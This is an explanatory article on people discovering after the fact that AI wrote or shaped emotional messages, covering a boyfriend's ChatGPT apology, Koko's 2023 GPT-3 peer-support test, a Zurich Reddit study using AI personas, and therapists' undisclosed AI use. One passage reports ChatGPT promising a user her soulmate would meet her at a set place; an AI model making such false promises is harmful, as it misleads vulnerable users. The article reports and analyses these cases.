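# Learning afterwards that an AI took part in an emotional exchange

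## What does it mean to learn afterwards that an AI took part?

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use at the end of 2022, some people have used AI systems to find words to console others or apologize. Some also confide in an AI system directly. An emotional exchange is a conversation or message in which one side seeks or receives comfort, understanding or closeness, and the recipient is the person who receives that support. Recipients do not always know that an AI took part, and some find out only later. Psychologists have studied how this knowledge affects the support. Ethicists and lawmakers argue about who should have told the recipient, and when.

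*My boyfriend sent me a heartfelt message*, an article in the British newspaper the i, describes a 22-year-old student in Boston whom it calls Avery. In January 2024, she quarrelled with her boyfriend because he had dismissed her account of a bad night out. She wrote him a long text about why she was upset and asked him to read it carefully. Fifteen minutes later he sent a long apology that validated everything she felt. She thanked him and was content for a few minutes, but then she reread the apology and thought it was too good to be true. She put her own message into ChatGPT, asked for an apology in response, and got almost the same text. When she confronted him, he admitted it, and she felt "a little bit like a fool".

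The wording of the apology was the same before and after Avery found out that ChatGPT had produced it. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) distinguishes a judgment about a reply from a judgment about its source: disclosure changes only what the reader believes about the source. But Avery objected to how her boyfriend had used ChatGPT, not only to the fact that a machine had produced the text. He had pasted in her message and sent back the result. She said she would have felt differently if he had typed out his own thoughts and asked ChatGPT to help him express them.

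### How much the AI did

The AI partner is at one end. It holds the conversation itself, with no human sending the messages. Companion apps, in which an AI character plays a friend, partner or confidant, normally do this openly. An AI can also do this covertly, while the recipient believes a person is typing.

Avery instead received an AI-drafted message, which a human sent but an AI wrote in whole or in part. The peer-support service Koko, the subject of a public dispute in 2023, also used AI-drafted messages. The difference between receiving drafted messages and talking to an AI partner can be small. The artist Olivia Tai sets up a box in public places for anonymous confessions about AI, and ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) quotes one of them: "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." A human presumably sent each text, but for most purposes the boyfriend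 was talking to an AI.

Many people use AI more lightly than that. Whitney, 37, in Bustle's *Is ChatGPT Ruining Your Friendships?*, gets three suggested replies from ChatGPT, picks the best, reworks it to sound like herself and removes the long dashes that might give it away. Once, when she was stung by something her best friend had said, she talked it over with ChatGPT and decided to say nothing, so no AI text reached the friend. Similarly, when AI writes the notes on a counseling session, the client hears only the counselor's words but may not know that software has processed what they said to write a summary.

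Two scales from *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) help to sort these cases. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it can act without the sender's supervision. A spelling corrector that asks before each change is low on both, while a system that rewrites every message without showing the sender is high on both. Whitney's replies may be high in magnitude, but she supervises them closely.

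Neither scale measures how much the sender put in, which is what Avery cared about. The advice columnist Anna Pulley raises the same issue in *Ask Anna* (2026), replying to a reader whose boyfriend had been texting her with ChatGPT's help. Her main question is whether the AI polished his communication or generated it. A man who lists his feelings and asks for better wording has done something different from a man who asks for a romantic good-morning text. Yet the AI may have written every word of both messages, so the recipient cannot tell them apart by reading them.

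### How people find out

Up-front disclosure means telling the recipient before or at the start of the exchange that an AI is involved. Late disclosure means telling them after the exchange, or after a relationship has formed. Exposure means the recipient learns of the AI without the responsible person telling them.

Some late disclosures are planned from the beginning. Researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months posting AI-generated comments from multiple accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They then notified the forum's moderators as "part of a disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025). Because the forum is for debate rather than emotional support, the case offers only indirect evidence about comfort. However, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction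 Watch, 2025) lists a rape victim and a trauma counselor specializing in abuse among the invented personas. The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users, who therefore learned of the AI's involvement from a third party rather than from the researchers.

Avery's boyfriend told her the truth because she asked. An honest answer to a direct question counts as late disclosure, but it depends on the recipient having a reason to ask. By the time Avery asked, she had almost worked out the answer herself, and she might never have known if she hadn't reread the message.

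Pulley's correspondent found out by accident four months into the relationship, when her boyfriend sent a long, affectionate text with the line "Here's a message you can send to your girlfriend" still at the top. Some clients have learned in a similarly accidental way that their therapist was using ChatGPT. Such an accident makes it fairly clear that AI was involved in one message, but leaves the recipient very unsure about all the others. The correspondent wondered whether any of her boyfriend's earlier messages had really come from him.

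Recipients are less certain to be right when they detect the AI themselves. Ella, 31, had spent two years rebuilding a friendship after telling her friend that she had not felt supported through a run of family deaths. On the anniversary of her grandmother's death, the friend sent condolences that struck Ella as robotic and full of em dashes. According to Bustle, she answered only "Thank you for your kind words" and about a week later took the message as a sign to let the friendship go. She never asked whether the friend had used AI. Plenty of people use em dashes, and some write stiffly about death, so she may have ended the friendship partly because of a mistaken suspicion.

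A third party can also raise the suspicion. Christianity Today's *My Deepest Condolences. Signed, ChatGPT* describes a person who received a supportive text during a divorce and found it "canned". A friend then pointed to its straight apostrophes as a mark of AI writing. Straight apostrophes are weak evidence, since many people type them.

These routes differ in how sure the recipient can be, whether anyone is ready to explain, and how long the recipient has held the mistaken belief. Avery held hers for minutes, while Pulley's correspondent may have held hers for the whole relationship.

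### Harm, consent and trust

People discussing these cases often fail to distinguish between harm, consent and trust. Harm covers distress, the loss of comfort that a message had given, and loss of privacy. Consent depends on whether the person agreed to what happened. The trust at issue may be in the sender, in the service that carried the exchange, or in messages from other people.

Avery's boyfriend pasted her text into a chatbot without her consent. She lost some privacy at that moment, and would have lost it even if she had never found out. She felt foolish only when she learned what he had done.

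People can be harmed even when nobody hides the AI's involvement. Michigan Public (2026) describes a woman named Small who knew she was talking to ChatGPT. She received messages from it promising that her soulmate would meet her at a particular place and time. She went twice, and no one came. Small was hurt, but a label reading "this is an AI" would have given her no new information.

A lack of consent does not always cause noticeable harm. Aaron, a 50-year-old property manager who appears in the same article as Avery, went on a pub crawl with the only set of car keys and left his wife stranded. He sent her an apology drafted by ChatGPT. She had not agreed to this, but when she found out, she was neither surprised nor hurt. They had played with the tool before, and they later laughed about the apology. It would be a stretch to say he wronged her, but he could not have been certain she would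 take it well when he sent it.

In the Zurich dispute, one side argued about harm and the other about consent. The university defended publication of the study partly by saying that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". Even if that was correct, it would not answer the moderator who told Retraction Watch that the researchers had not asked beforehand and had actively manipulated the forum's members. The information scientist Casey Fiesler rejected the university's position on both counts, writing that the researchers had deceived people without their consent and that harm had resulted.

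Trust can suffer among people who never received an AI message, including forum members who had no contact with the Zurich accounts. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would now believe they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Openness doesn't always protect trust either. Pulley writes that a friend had told her about using chatbots to soften difficult texts, which she understood. When the friend later sent her something that sounded like a chatbot, it still gave her pause.

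### Label experiments and reveal experiments

Anecdotes cannot show how common or strong such reactions are, so researchers have turned to experiments. Most use one of two designs, each suited to a different question.

In a label experiment, researchers tell people different things about the source of a message before asking them to judge it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, had participants describe a recent emotional experience and wait 60 seconds for a reply. They told some participants that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was. Everyone then read an AI-generated reply and rated its empathy. Because the AI wrote for both groups and the labels were assigned at random, a difference between the groups' ratings can be attributed to the label. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et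 al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the procedure with a different model. Zhao also asked how much participants thought the source they hadn't been told about had helped with the reply. This is a sensible check because people told that a human is replying may suspect a chatbot.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 texts from earlier research that gave advice to a friend facing a breakup. People had written half of them and an AI model the other half, and each participant rated five. In the first experiment, the researchers told each participant that all five came from humans, that all five came from AI, or nothing about authorship, regardless of who had written them. These participants judged advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants received a reply to their own experience.

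In a reveal experiment, people judge a message, then learn its source and judge it again. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, told 120 participants about Anna, who was in hospital either after giving birth or with a terminal illness, and showed them a card from her friend Roberta. Participants rated the card's creativity, authenticity and respect. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, had used ChatGPT, or had asked the florist to write it, and rated it again. The florist is a useful comparison because, if participants lower their ratings equally for the florist and ChatGPT, they may be bothered that Roberta didn't write the card rather than that a machine did.

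*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) varied how much AI involvement was disclosed to readers. Its 261 participants rated the supposed writers of texts that included an apology and a letter to a friend in hospital. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written all the texts. The study can show how reactions change with the share of sentences attributed to AI, but this measure doesn't capture the difference between polishing and generating, which mattered to Avery.

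Label experiments cannot show the effect of late disclosure, because participants rate the messages before any false label is corrected. Participants told that a message came from an AI know this from the start, while those wrongly told that it came from a human believe so until they have given their ratings. Festor and colleagues, for instance, revealed the deception only in a debriefing at the end. No participant in such a study rates a message from Avery's position, after taking comfort in it as a human's work and then learning otherwise.

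Let H be the average rating from people who believe that a human wrote the message, A the rating from people who knew from the start that an AI wrote it, and R the rating from people who first believed in a human author and then learned the truth. A label experiment measures A − H, the effect of knowing the source, while a reveal experiment measures R − H, the effect of finding out later. To learn whether late disclosure lowers ratings more than up-front disclosure, a researcher needs R − A, which requires both groups, with comparable readers rating the same message. R could be lower than A if people resent having been misled, or higher if some of their good first impression remains.

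Reveal experiments have their own weaknesses. Asking the same question before and after a piece of news suggests to participants that their answer should change. Dorigoni and Giardino partly guard against this, because the participants who learned that Roberta did write the card also rated it twice. The mistaken belief is also usually mild, and participants form it themselves. A study by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain, described in Dolan (2026), *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, planted a firmer one. In it, 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated excerpts from therapy conversations first with the sources hidden, then with the sources deliberately swapped, and finally with the true sources revealed. This is closer to deception followed by correction, although the students were judging other people's therapy.

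In all three reveal studies, a researcher tells readers within a single study that an AI was involved in a message that was never meant for them. Avery, by contrast, learned this from the man who had sent the apology. A direct test would need people who had sought comfort for their own troubles, with some told about the AI at the start and others only after the support had helped them. Researchers would have to mislead people in distress to run this test.

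## What happened at Koko in 2023?

On January 6, 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health nonprofit Koko, wrote on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to support about 4,000 people. In the thread, which Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes, Morris said that recipients had rated the messages highly, but that "it didn't work" once people found out that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had comforted troubled people with AI-drafted messages, told them afterwards, and seen the comfort disappear, but within days Morris was telling reporters that this had not happened. If it had, it would be better evidence about late disclosure than any of the experiments described so far.

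### How the test worked

Koko runs a peer-support service, in which users rather than therapists help each other. Users are anonymous, and a program called Koko Bot carries messages between them. Vice's reporters tried the service on Discord, a chat platform. The bot asked them to choose a topic, such as school, family or eating disorders, and then to describe their problem and their "most negative thought" about it. It sent the post to another user. While the reporters waited, the bot invited them to help someone else by choosing an opening such as "I've been there" and adding a few sentences.

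For a few days in October 2022, people who volunteered to help on Koko could also ask Koko Bot for a reply drafted by GPT-3. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the volunteer could edit the draft, send it or reject it. The recipient saw a notice that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In Fast Company's *People are using AI for therapy*, Morris gave the wording as "Someone replied to you, cowritten by Koko bot". The recipient could rate the reply as good, okay or bad, like any other reply on Koko.

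OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the test, but some coverage, including Gizmodo's headline and *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, identifies the model as ChatGPT. A volunteer had to approve each message, so recipients were not chatting with an AI partner.

Morris reported that volunteers had used GPT-3 for about 30,000 messages. Response times fell by half, to "well under a minute", and recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those humans had written on their own (p < .001). If GPT-3's help had made no difference, a ratings gap at least that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. With tens of thousands of messages, even a small gap can reach that level, and Morris did not say how large it was. Volunteers also chose whether to use GPT-3. Those who did may already have been better helpers,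 or may have used it mainly for posts that were easy to answer, so GPT-3's drafts may not explain the higher ratings.

It is also unclear how much of each message came from GPT-3. The psychologist John Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, complained that Morris had not said how many drafts the volunteers edited significantly. A response time of well under a minute leaves little time for rewriting, and Morris told Vice that he could recognize some messages as "largely unedited by the help provider". *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing for peer support, calls it an open question how volunteers negotiate authorship with the AI.

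Morris told Vice that Koko had no plan to publish the study, and no paper or dataset appears to have come out since. His statements are therefore the only source for the figures.

### Who learned that a machine had helped?

Morris contradicts himself on this point in his thread. He wrote that the messages stopped working "once people learned" about the machine, but he also wrote, "Everyone knew about the feature when it was live for a few days." If everyone knew at the time, nobody could have learned about it afterwards.

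He told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said users knew from the start, because Koko had explained the feature when they joined and had put the notice on every AI-assisted message. He told Vice that over time the "flavor" of the messages begins to show, "(at least to me)", which ones come more or less straight from the bot. He told Fast Company that he "misspoke" in the thread, and that recipients who saw the notice "really liked it". The lack of feeling was his own: he had been trying out the technology for a year, and when he got such a reply it seemed right, "But I don't feel supported."

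This account is convenient for Morris because it clears Koko of deceiving its users, and he gave it only after the backlash had begun. But it would explain the thread, since recipients could have rated the messages highly throughout while the team shut the feature down because, as Morris told Gizmodo, it "felt kind of sterile". Some evidence suggests that other readers share his reaction to unedited AI text. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) reports a test with independent users of TalkLife, another peer-support platform. They judged replies authentic 69.55% of the time when humans wrote them alone, 65.38% when humans wrote them with AI help, and 36.49% when an AI wrote them alone. These users were judging replies to other people's posts, so the result is weak evidence of how a recipient would feel.

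Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, published later in 2023, gives a different version of the Koko story. It reports that Koko's leaders found that users could often tell when a bot had written a reply, and disliked such replies once they knew. It cites Morris's Twitter thread for the experiment and quotes him as saying that "we prefer the messiness of human interactions", where "we" could mean users, his team or people in general. If users did detect the AI and turn against the messages, Koko should have ratings or complaints that show it, but Morris has pointed only to ratings that went up.

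Those ratings compare AI-assisted messages that carried a notice with messages that humans wrote alone. If recipients read and understood the notice, the ratings are fairly encouraging evidence about up-front disclosure, although the messages differed in their wording as well as their labels. To measure the effect of late disclosure, Koko would have needed a second rating from recipients who had just learned that an AI was involved, and Morris has never described collecting one.

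Recipients may not have understood the notice, however, because it named Koko Bot and did not mention GPT-3 or AI. Morris argued that users were familiar with the bot because they corresponded with it all the time. But Koko Bot handled every exchange on the service, so a user could easily have thought that "in collaboration with Koko Bot" meant the bot had delivered the message. Grohol called the wording cryptic. Koko's page on Discord promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". How users understood the notice would also depend partly on what Koko told them when they joined, but neither Vice nor Gizmodo quotes that text.

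A user who did not realize from the notice that GPT-3 was involved might have learned it from the news three months later. That user would have been in much the same position as Avery, but with no one to confront, because Koko's users are anonymous and do not hold continuing conversations. Vice, Gizmodo and Fast Company do not mention any such user in their coverage. Gizmodo said the unhappy users were on Twitter rather than Koko.

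Later writers have nonetheless treated the tweet as a finding about Koko's users. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) states that users "felt misled upon realizing they were interacting with AI rather than human counselors". Koko's helpers were never counselors, and no published evidence shows that recipients felt misled. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* says Morris claimed that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned of the AI, but the tweets that Vice and Grohol quote contain no such claim. Morris's sentence is best read as a report of how the messages came to feel to him and his team. Koko has not made enough information public to establish what recipients felt, or whether any of them learned something new in January 2023.

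### The dispute over consent

Most critics objected to the test regardless of its result. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise red flags. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the AI. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people who seek mental health support are vulnerable, and that anyone who tries an unproven technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing.

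Several critics also asked why no institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, had examined the plan. Morris replied that the test was not a university study and would have been "exempt" if it had been one. He said that Koko collected no names, email addresses or other identifying information, and that the test involved no deception and no added risk. He added that earlier and more complex research by Koko had been exempt. Gizmodo agreed that Koko, a private organization working outside formal medicine, had not needed a board's approval. It also corrected its article, which had wrongly said that experimenting on people without informed consent is always illegal.

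Morris's case is stronger on deception than on consent. If the notice was clear, Koko did not deceive recipients about who wrote the messages. But a person can know that a bot helped with a reply without having agreed to take part in a test of it, and Grohol's main complaint was that consent has to be informed. The notice also came with the reply, after GPT-3 had processed the recipient's account of the problem.

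Morris has described the feature as opt-in, but it is not entirely clear what he means. In the Twitter thread, he was talking about the volunteers, who could choose whether to use GPT-3. Stephanie Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, reports that he later said recipients had opted in too. He may have been referring to what he told Vice in 2023, that recipients saw the notice and "could decide to read or not". That is not much of a choice for someone in distress who has been waiting for an answer.

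Morris argued that Koko did not need informed consent, in part because it did not plan to publish the results. Without publication, outsiders cannot check whether the messages did any harm. Torous told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished, which he thought a shame because many of the products could be helpful. Grohol doubted whether Koko had measured harm at all. A rating of good, okay or bad shows whether the recipient liked a reply, but someone who liked it could still be worse off the next day.

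Grohol also saw a pattern. He writes that Koko released its bot onto two Reddit forums without warning in January 2017 to look for signs of distress in people's posts, and that it soon had to leave because users were angry. He thought people probably wouldn't have discovered the GPT-3 test if Morris had not tweeted about it. Morris told Gizmodo that he had tweeted because he wanted to be transparent.

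After the backlash, Morris wrote in Koko's post *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) that the drafts were like the ready-made birthday greetings on social media sites, which people can adapt before sending. The comparison is less apt for a volunteer who approves a draft within seconds than for one who rewrites it. Morris also announced that Koko's clinical advisory board would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, including review by an institutional board. Grohol responded that Koko should have consulted its advisers before the test.

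### What Koko had already found in 2018

Morris had studied reactions to machine empathy before, with a clearer design and published results. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies on Koko, then a for-profit company that employed three of the four authors.

The larger study included 37,169 people who signed up in August and September 2016. Language models could not yet write convincing replies, so Koko's bot reused old ones. When someone posted a problem, the system searched an archive of 72,785 earlier posts for those with similar distinctive words. It then compared the closest candidates by meaning, using a measure that can match texts that share few words. For roughly one post in ten, the match was close enough that the bot offered a well-rated reply to the old post as its own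 idea. Koko did not tell users that a person had originally written it.

Users rated 79.2% of the bot's 3,770 replies as good or okay, but they were significantly more likely to give a "good" rating to replies that came directly from their peers. Some of the bot's replies were plainly wrong for the recipient. For example, a user nervous about a girl he liked got encouragement meant for a girl nervous about a boy. The study therefore cannot show whether users disliked getting replies from a machine or disliked getting badly matched replies.

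In January 2018, Morris and colleagues tested how labeling a reply as the bot's affected its rating, in an experiment with 1,284 new users. Every participant received a reply written by a peer. Koko randomly assigned about two-thirds to see an ordinary introduction: "Someone replied to your post. Let's check it out." For the others, the bot presented the reply as its own: "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Of those who saw the ordinary introduction, 60.6% (510 of 842) rated the reply as good, compared with 51.6% (227 of 440) of those who saw the bot's.

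The difference is nine percentage points, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. The abstract gives p = .02, while the main text gives p < .01. The main text's chi-square of 9.23 with two degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value just under .01, so the abstract's figure is probably a mistake.

This evidence is unusually direct in one respect, because the participants had asked for help with their own troubles and were rating the replies they received. But like other label experiments, it measures only the effect of up-front disclosure, and the label may not account for the whole difference. Morris and colleagues note that the bot's self-deprecation, which they hoped would make users more lenient, may have made them more critical, and that some users may not have believed a robot had written the reply. The robot's introduction also began "While you wait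 for responses", which indicated that no human had answered yet, and some of the users' disappointment may have been about that. Koko's users were also young, averaging about 18 in a 2017 survey, and older people might react differently.

The experiment also created the reverse of Avery's situation. About 440 people received human-written replies that they thought came from a robot. Morris and colleagues describe no debriefing, so these users may never have learned that a person had read their post and written back.

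The 2018 result seems to conflict with the 2022 ratings, in which messages that carried the bot's name were rated higher than messages from humans alone. GPT-3's drafts may have been good enough to outweigh any penalty for the label. "Cowritten by Koko bot" is also a milder label than "I'm just a robot", since it indicates that a human was involved. Many recipients may also have overlooked or misunderstood the notice, in which case their high ratings are not evidence of how people respond to disclosure. Koko could have tested this by randomly varying the notice, as it had varied the introduction in 2018.

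The 2018 paper may also help explain Morris's 2023 tweet that "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty". He and his co-authors wrote that the effort of composing a supportive reply might matter as much as its substance, and that this effort is lost when an algorithm generates the text. In the tweet he seems to have been repeating a view he already held, which is another reason to doubt that he had just learned it from Koko's users.

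Koko has since shifted its research to self-guided exercises that take about ten minutes. Kantor (2025) interviewed Morris about this work in *We have to reach young people where they are*. Morris described a trial with roughly 8,000 people in which Koko's exercise did better than the other entries on 10 of 12 measures. Koko was also starting partnerships with AI platforms and companion chatbots so that young people struggling there could find other help. When Kantor asked what hadn't worked, Morris mentioned relying too much on particular platforms and disappointing results in parts of India. He did not mention the GPT-3 test in the published interview.

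## What happens when a therapist or an institution is found to have used AI?

Koko's volunteers were anonymous, and the people they helped would probably never hear from them again. A therapist's client, by contrast, pays for regular attention from one person, sometimes for years, and can confront them. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review published an article by journalist Laurie Clarke about clients who had found out that their therapists were using ChatGPT or similar tools. *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, by Al-Sibai, recounts three of the cases, including Clarke's own.

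### Three clients who found out

Declan, 31, from Los Angeles, was having an online session over a poor connection and suggested that they both turn off their cameras. His therapist accidentally shared his screen, and Declan watched him put Declan's words into ChatGPT and pick out parts of the answers to use. Declan kept quiet and began offering ChatGPT's suggestions as his own thoughts, agreeing for example that his thinking might be too black and white. The therapist seemed to take this for progress. Declan confronted him at their next session, which was their last. The therapist admitted it, started crying and said he had run out of ideas for helping Declan. Declan likened the conversation to a "weird breakup", and the therapist still charged him for the session.

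Hope, 25, messaged her therapist for support after her dog died. The therapist sent a seemingly heartfelt reply about how hard it must be not to have him by her side, but had forgotten to delete a line at the top about giving the message a "more human, heartfelt" tone. Hope said she felt strange at first and then "kind of betrayed", and that it definitely affected her trust in the therapist. She had started therapy because she had difficulty with trust. When Hope asked about the message, the therapist admitted using AI and explained that she had never had a dog herself.

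Clarke sent her therapist a sensitive email and got a reply that was longer and more polished than usual. At first it heartened her, because the length suggested that the therapist had taken time over everything she had raised. Then she noticed an unfamiliar font and a style of dash that is uncommon in Britain, where both women live. The therapist said she dictates her longer emails to AI, but Clarke still couldn't "entirely shake the suspicion" that the therapist had pasted her whole email into ChatGPT.

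All three therapists admitted at least part of what they had done once their clients asked. But an admission may settle little, as in Clarke's case. If her therapist only dictated the email and the AI tidied it, the thoughts in it were the therapist's own. If Clarke's suspicion is right, a private email went to an outside company, and the validation that pleased her may have come from the AI. Clarke can't check which happened. Al-Sibai doesn't report whether Clarke or Hope stayed with their therapists.

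These cases don't show how often such discoveries do harm. After her own experience, Clarke looked on Reddit for others who had caught their therapists using AI. Clients who never noticed would not have answered her, and those who noticed but didn't mind had little reason to.

### What is different about therapy

Friends and partners can also pass off ChatGPT's words as their own, as Avery's boyfriend did, but therapy clients like Declan pay for a trained person's attention and judgment. A therapist who is stuck can consult a colleague or refer the client to someone else, and both are normal practice. Declan's therapist instead let him believe the questions came from a clinician.

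Clients are also paying for a relationship with their therapist. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) counts the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and client, among the central mechanisms of effective treatment, together with empathy and positive regard. If Blease and colleagues are right, a discovery like Hope's can weaken the treatment, though nobody measured this in her case or the others. Many therapists also see the relationship as central to their work. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* analyzes comments from 354 of the clinicians in the same survey. These clinicians considered AI appropriate for documentation and report writing but had marked reservations about using it in direct therapeutic work.

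Clients also tell therapists things they have told no one else, and a therapist who uses an AI tool may pass these on to the company that runs it. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), 39 of 294 AI users said they had entered protected health information, such as names, diagnoses or notes. Most of the 39 said their tool complied with HIPAA, the federal law that limits the release of medical information. Four said it did not and they had no contract requiring the company to protect the data. The respondents were reporting their own conduct, so the true numbers may be higher.

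### When a client suspects AI

Clients sometimes suspect AI when there is none. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India between May 2024 and March 2025. Trained human counselors handled every conversation, and the helpline did not allow them to use AI. A language model identified 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client voiced a suspicion that they were talking to an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

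About a fifth of the suspicious clients said they wanted a human, and two said they would prefer an AI. The suspicion often followed replies that were impersonal, repetitive or slow, or questions that the counselor hadn't answered. A counselor handling several chats from a standard script can easily produce all of these. Some clients may also have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages. The study counts only suspicions that clients put into words, so more clients may have had doubts.

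In 975 of the study's conversations, the counselor reassured the client, for example by saying that this was not AI, and 82% of these clients then became less suspicious or moved on. In the other 182, the counselor returned to the client's problem without addressing the client's suspicion, and more than half of those clients pressed further, grew frustrated or left. Counselors chose how to respond, so the clients they reassured may have been easier to reassure. Still, someone in crisis who asks whether a person is there will plausibly take an evasive reply badly.

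The reassurance was also true, as far as the helpline knew. A therapist who has been using ChatGPT cannot honestly give the same reassurance, and the study includes no cases in which a counselor had to answer yes.

### AI that only takes notes

Many therapists now use software that records and transcribes sessions and drafts the clinical notes. Unlike Hope and Clarke, their clients don't have to wonder whose words they are getting, but they can still object to the software.

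NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, broadcast in May 2026, describes Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Arkansas who had been seeing her therapist for two years. When the therapist mentioned trying an AI note-taker, Quinn asked for time to research it first because she wanted to know where her words would go. Halfway through the same session, she noticed that the therapist wasn't writing anything and realized that a propped-up iPad was recording her. She froze, then kept talking, and began to feel sick only after she left. "I felt completely violated," she said. She canceled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn said the trust was gone, and by January she had found another therapist.

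Unlike the therapists in Clarke's article, Quinn's therapist told her about the tool beforehand. Quinn asked to decide later, but the therapist used it anyway. Quinn's complaint is therefore mainly about consent, and a clearer explanation of the software would not have resolved it.

How the vendor handles the data also matters, but may not reassure someone in her position. The company Berries told NPR that its tool deletes audio immediately, keeps transcripts on HIPAA-compliant servers, and does not use therapy sessions to train its models. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, pointed out that HIPAA-compliant systems still suffer breaches. She added that people often sign consent forms without reading them, and that therapists should raise any recording in conversation. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist, worried that clients would hold back if they felt something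 else was listening. An error in an AI-written note could also end up in court if someone subpoenaed the record.

Other therapists find these tools a great relief. Kym Tolson, who uses Berries and consults for the company, said a note now takes her about two minutes instead of 15 to 20. She tells clients about the recording in advance, makes it optional and checks each note, because the software sometimes invents things. Two of the 12 clinicians interviewed in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, 2026) said that not having to remember every detail helped them concentrate on the client. Three mentioned clients who were uncomfortable with AI or did not consent to it. A client's refusal need not harm the relationship if the therapist accepts it.

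### The Vanderbilt email

People can feel that they have caught an institution using AI even when it disclosed that use. On February 13, 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed students about the shooting and urged them to care for one another. At the bottom of the email, the office described the text as a paraphrase of a "personal communication" from ChatGPT, the term academics use when citing a private letter or conversation.

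The student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, reported on the line, and students reacted angrily. One told the paper that having a computer write a message about community and reflection was a twisted irony. An associate dean apologized the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment. She and a colleague stepped back from their duties in the office while the college investigated.

The office had not hidden its use of ChatGPT, but disclosed this only in the last line of the email. Students who read from the top would have taken the message as their college's own words until they reached that line. Those who stopped early would have learned about ChatGPT from the newspaper or from each other rather than from the office.

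Moving the disclosure to the top of the email would probably not have satisfied the student who saw an irony in the message. She objected that the office had given AI a task that staff should have done themselves, and she could have said the same however early the office disclosed it. The email is also only indirect evidence about therapy, because it went to a whole college and its readers had not confided in anyone or asked for a reply.

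### How many therapists use AI, and how many tell clients

Therapists' use of AI has grown quickly. In an American Psychological Association survey of 1,742 psychologists, 56% had used AI tools in the past year, up from 29% in 2024 (ICT&health, *Psychologists embrace AI, but concerns over safety intensify*, 2025). Blease and colleagues surveyed 766 clinicians in 30 countries in early 2026, and 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in their therapy practice at least once. More than half of these clinicians worked in Germany, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

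Regular use is less common. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% used AI at work daily or weekly, mostly to look things up and check facts. About half of Johnson's 278 Australian respondents used AI to transcribe sessions at least once a week. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, 26% of psychiatrists in the United States and Canada used AI for notes, although the association's summary of the survey gives 20%.

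These surveys show little about how often clients receive words that an AI wrote. Blease and colleagues asked about session notes, treatment planning and communication with colleagues, but their list of purposes did not include messages to clients. In the National Register survey, 72 of the 294 AI users used it to generate emails, some of which may have gone to clients like Clarke and others to insurers or colleagues.

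The National Register also asked about consent. Of the AI users, 40.9% said they obtain informed consent before using AI with patient data, 26.8% said they do not, and 32.3% said it was conditional. Many may have been answering hypothetically, since only 13.3% of the users said they had entered protected health information at all. A therapist could also draft a condolence message without entering anything that identifies the client, and reasonably think that the question didn't apply. The 26.8% figure therefore doesn't show that a quarter of therapists who use AI are deceiving their clients.

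### What professional guidance asks of therapists

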